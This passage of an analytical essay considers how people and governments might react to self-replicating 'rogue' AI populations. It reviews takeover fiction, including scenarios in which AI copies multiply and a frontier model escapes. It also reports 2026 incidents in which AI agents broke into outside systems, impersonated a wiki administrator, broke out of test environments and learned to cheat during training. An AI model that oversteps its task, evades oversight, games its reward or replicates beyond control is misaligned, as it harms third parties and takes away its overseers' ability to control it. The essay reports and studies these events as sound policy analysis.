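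The public response may depend more on disruption to daily life than on what an attack reveals. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and the panic buying that followed prompted a White House response. A rogue AI population that took a little computing power from each of millions of devices might do more total damage than either attack without noticeably disrupting daily life.

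People might also respond by buying more AI. A company under attack from rogue AIs would want AI to find and repair its weaknesses. This would be reasonable, and halting all AI could leave defenders worse off, but a rogue population might then make AI companies richer. A government that wanted to restrict those companies would need a plan prepared in advance, because officials in a crisis tend to adopt whatever policy is ready and looks easy.

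### Rogue populations in fiction

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a detailed scenario of a lasting rogue population. It branches off from *AI 2027*, the scenario behind the Washington exercise that Krueger described. In mid-2026, a developer publishes a model that can spread by itself, and some people launch copies with money and instructions to multiply. There are about 100,000 copies by November 2026, about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year.

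In November, about 70% of these AIs are trying to earn money, 20% are conducting cyberwarfare, 7% have various other goals, and 3% are actively destructive. Many still follow instructions from the people who launched them, so not all are rogue in the strict sense. Governments cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centres, so they focus on the most harmful ones.

People in the story notice the rogue AIs. Some protests against AI draw more than 50,000 people, and cloud companies have to check their customers thoroughly. But experts reassure the public that the rogue AIs have too little computing power to improve themselves much. By April 2027, 8% of Americans consider AI the country's most pressing problem, compared with 5% in the original scenario. Cloud companies profit from selling computing power to the rogue AIs, and a fifth of the public thinks AIs should have legal rights.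 A lasting population has time to gain customers and friends, which could make governments less willing to suppress it.

The leading AI company keeps building stronger models throughout the story. In October 2027, its best system, Agent-4, escapes. The United States and China start cooperating closely only after this escape. They build an aligned superintelligence together and introduce hardware that shuts out rogue AIs. Agent-4's successor, facing an opponent with far more resources, accepts a settlement that gives it territory in space.

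Ånestrand writes that in this ending, the constant crises caused by the weak rogue AIs keep up political support for international coordination, and the world ends up with two balanced powers instead of American dominance. But more than a year of living with rogue AIs does not stop the company from building Agent-4.

Other stories about escaped AI are less encouraging. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI escapes unnoticed and becomes powerful enough to defeat humanity, so people get no useful warning. In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, the developer announces the escape, but the AI is already very capable and makes demands of the US president within days.

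Only the fourth story, *AI and Leviathan*, has weak AIs leak onto the internet first, as in Ånestrand's. Countries respond by taking control of computing and telecommunications, and online platforms demand proof that their users are human. These measures make superintelligence arrive later than in the other stories, but people do not use the extra time to solve alignment, and some engineers eventually build a superintelligence without taking much care.

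These stories are weak evidence about what would happen, since their writers chose the endings. They are more useful for showing where a warning could fail. In both stories that begin with weak rogue AIs, people respond to those AIs but do much less about the more capable AI that somebody is still building.

The predictions whose dates have passed have not held up. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, the AI releases its pathogens in June 2026. Ånestrand expected the first rogue AIs at about the same time, but in October Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical. By late November, no public report had described even one lasting rogue copy, let alone 100,000. A few could exist without anyone knowing, but the population Ånestrand describes attacks power grids and ports, which people would probably have noticed. The prediction may turn out to be too early rather than wrong, since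 open-weight models can already copy themselves in laboratory tests.

### The incidents of 2026

The year brought many shorter incidents, and the responses to them are the best evidence of how people might react to a lasting rogue population. The July attack on Hugging Face was the most serious incident that OpenAI has identified. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent researching health spending broke into an Australian government statistics site, and that OpenAI took almost three months to notify the government. OpenAI has since said its agents' behaviour has affected dozens of third parties.

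Other developers and testers had similar problems. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that Claude models accessed the systems of three real organisations between April and July, and that a Google Gemini model breached three companies in May. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated one of its administrators. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 runs in the tests where agents tried to trick people into accepting malware. Investigators found no resulting harm.

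Before any of this became public, two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report relayed in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

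The public had missed some signs too. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that Anthropic had disclosed in April that its Mythos model could break out of its test environment, but only deep in a 244-page document. An attacker had also used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, but most of the reports came from little-known security firms. The essay suggests that the Hugging Face attack made more of an impression partly because the AI companies themselves said publicly that it mattered.

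A rogue population would probably lack such a messenger. A company might not recognise the copies as its own model, or might not want to admit it. People may also discount what AI companies say about their products, as Ciaran Martin did with Anthropic's study of replication.

### Were the agents rogue?

Several experts objected to how companies and journalists described these events. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that "rogue" and "loss of human control" obscure the difference between autonomy and a faulty reward function. OpenAI had told the models to do well on a hacking test, and they did what their training had rewarded. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that saying the model "went rogue" lets the company avoid admitting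 that it botched its own experiment.

OpenAI's findings partly support the critics. When it reran the hacking test with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Careless engineering, which a company can correct, therefore explains much of what happened.

But a faulty reward function is also a cause of misalignment. OpenAI found that complicated attempts to cheat had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced them. The critics are right that these agents were not rogue, but the attack can still be a warning about more capable systems. The ChatGPT safeguards work very well, but that would be less reassuring if the agents were running on stolen computers, where nobody would have installed the safeguards.

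### What people did about it

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It told staff to stop an activity after a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Later, it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its task or ask for authorisation. Amodei called for a more cautious pace of development across the industry.

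American politicians responded within weeks. Two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task without anyone telling it to.

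The White House chose a voluntary approach as well. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord has no legal force. Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Others took the attack as a reason to spread AI more widely. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington a week after the disclosure to press for the speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model. Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) describes an open letter in which dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged the US government not to ban open-weight models. The attack itself gave the companies an argument, because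 safeguards had prevented leading American models from helping Hugging Face investigate it, and Hugging Face had used a Chinese model instead.

Safety advocates drew the opposite conclusion from the same event. Perrigo notes that observers generally put open-weight models three to six months behind the best closed ones, and that people can sometimes remove the open-weight models' safeguards. People who expect these models to soon match the July agents have a strong reason to restrict them, but those who believe defenders need them have a strong reason not to.

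So far, these responses fit the prediction that lesser warnings would moderately increase caution. Companies delayed some work and governments began to classify and investigate incidents, but the government with the most influence over the leading companies did not require them to slow down. It is still early, since laws usually take more than a few months to pass, and most of the incidents did little visible harm.

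These episodes are also an imperfect comparison for a rogue population, because they were all short and people stopped them. OpenAI could end the July attack by shutting down its own test runs, and then tell the public what it had changed. Nobody could offer that reassurance about copies that were still running a year later, so they might cause more lasting concern. But there would also be nobody to hold responsible, whereas the subcommittee could write to Altman when it wanted to know about the Hugging Face attack.
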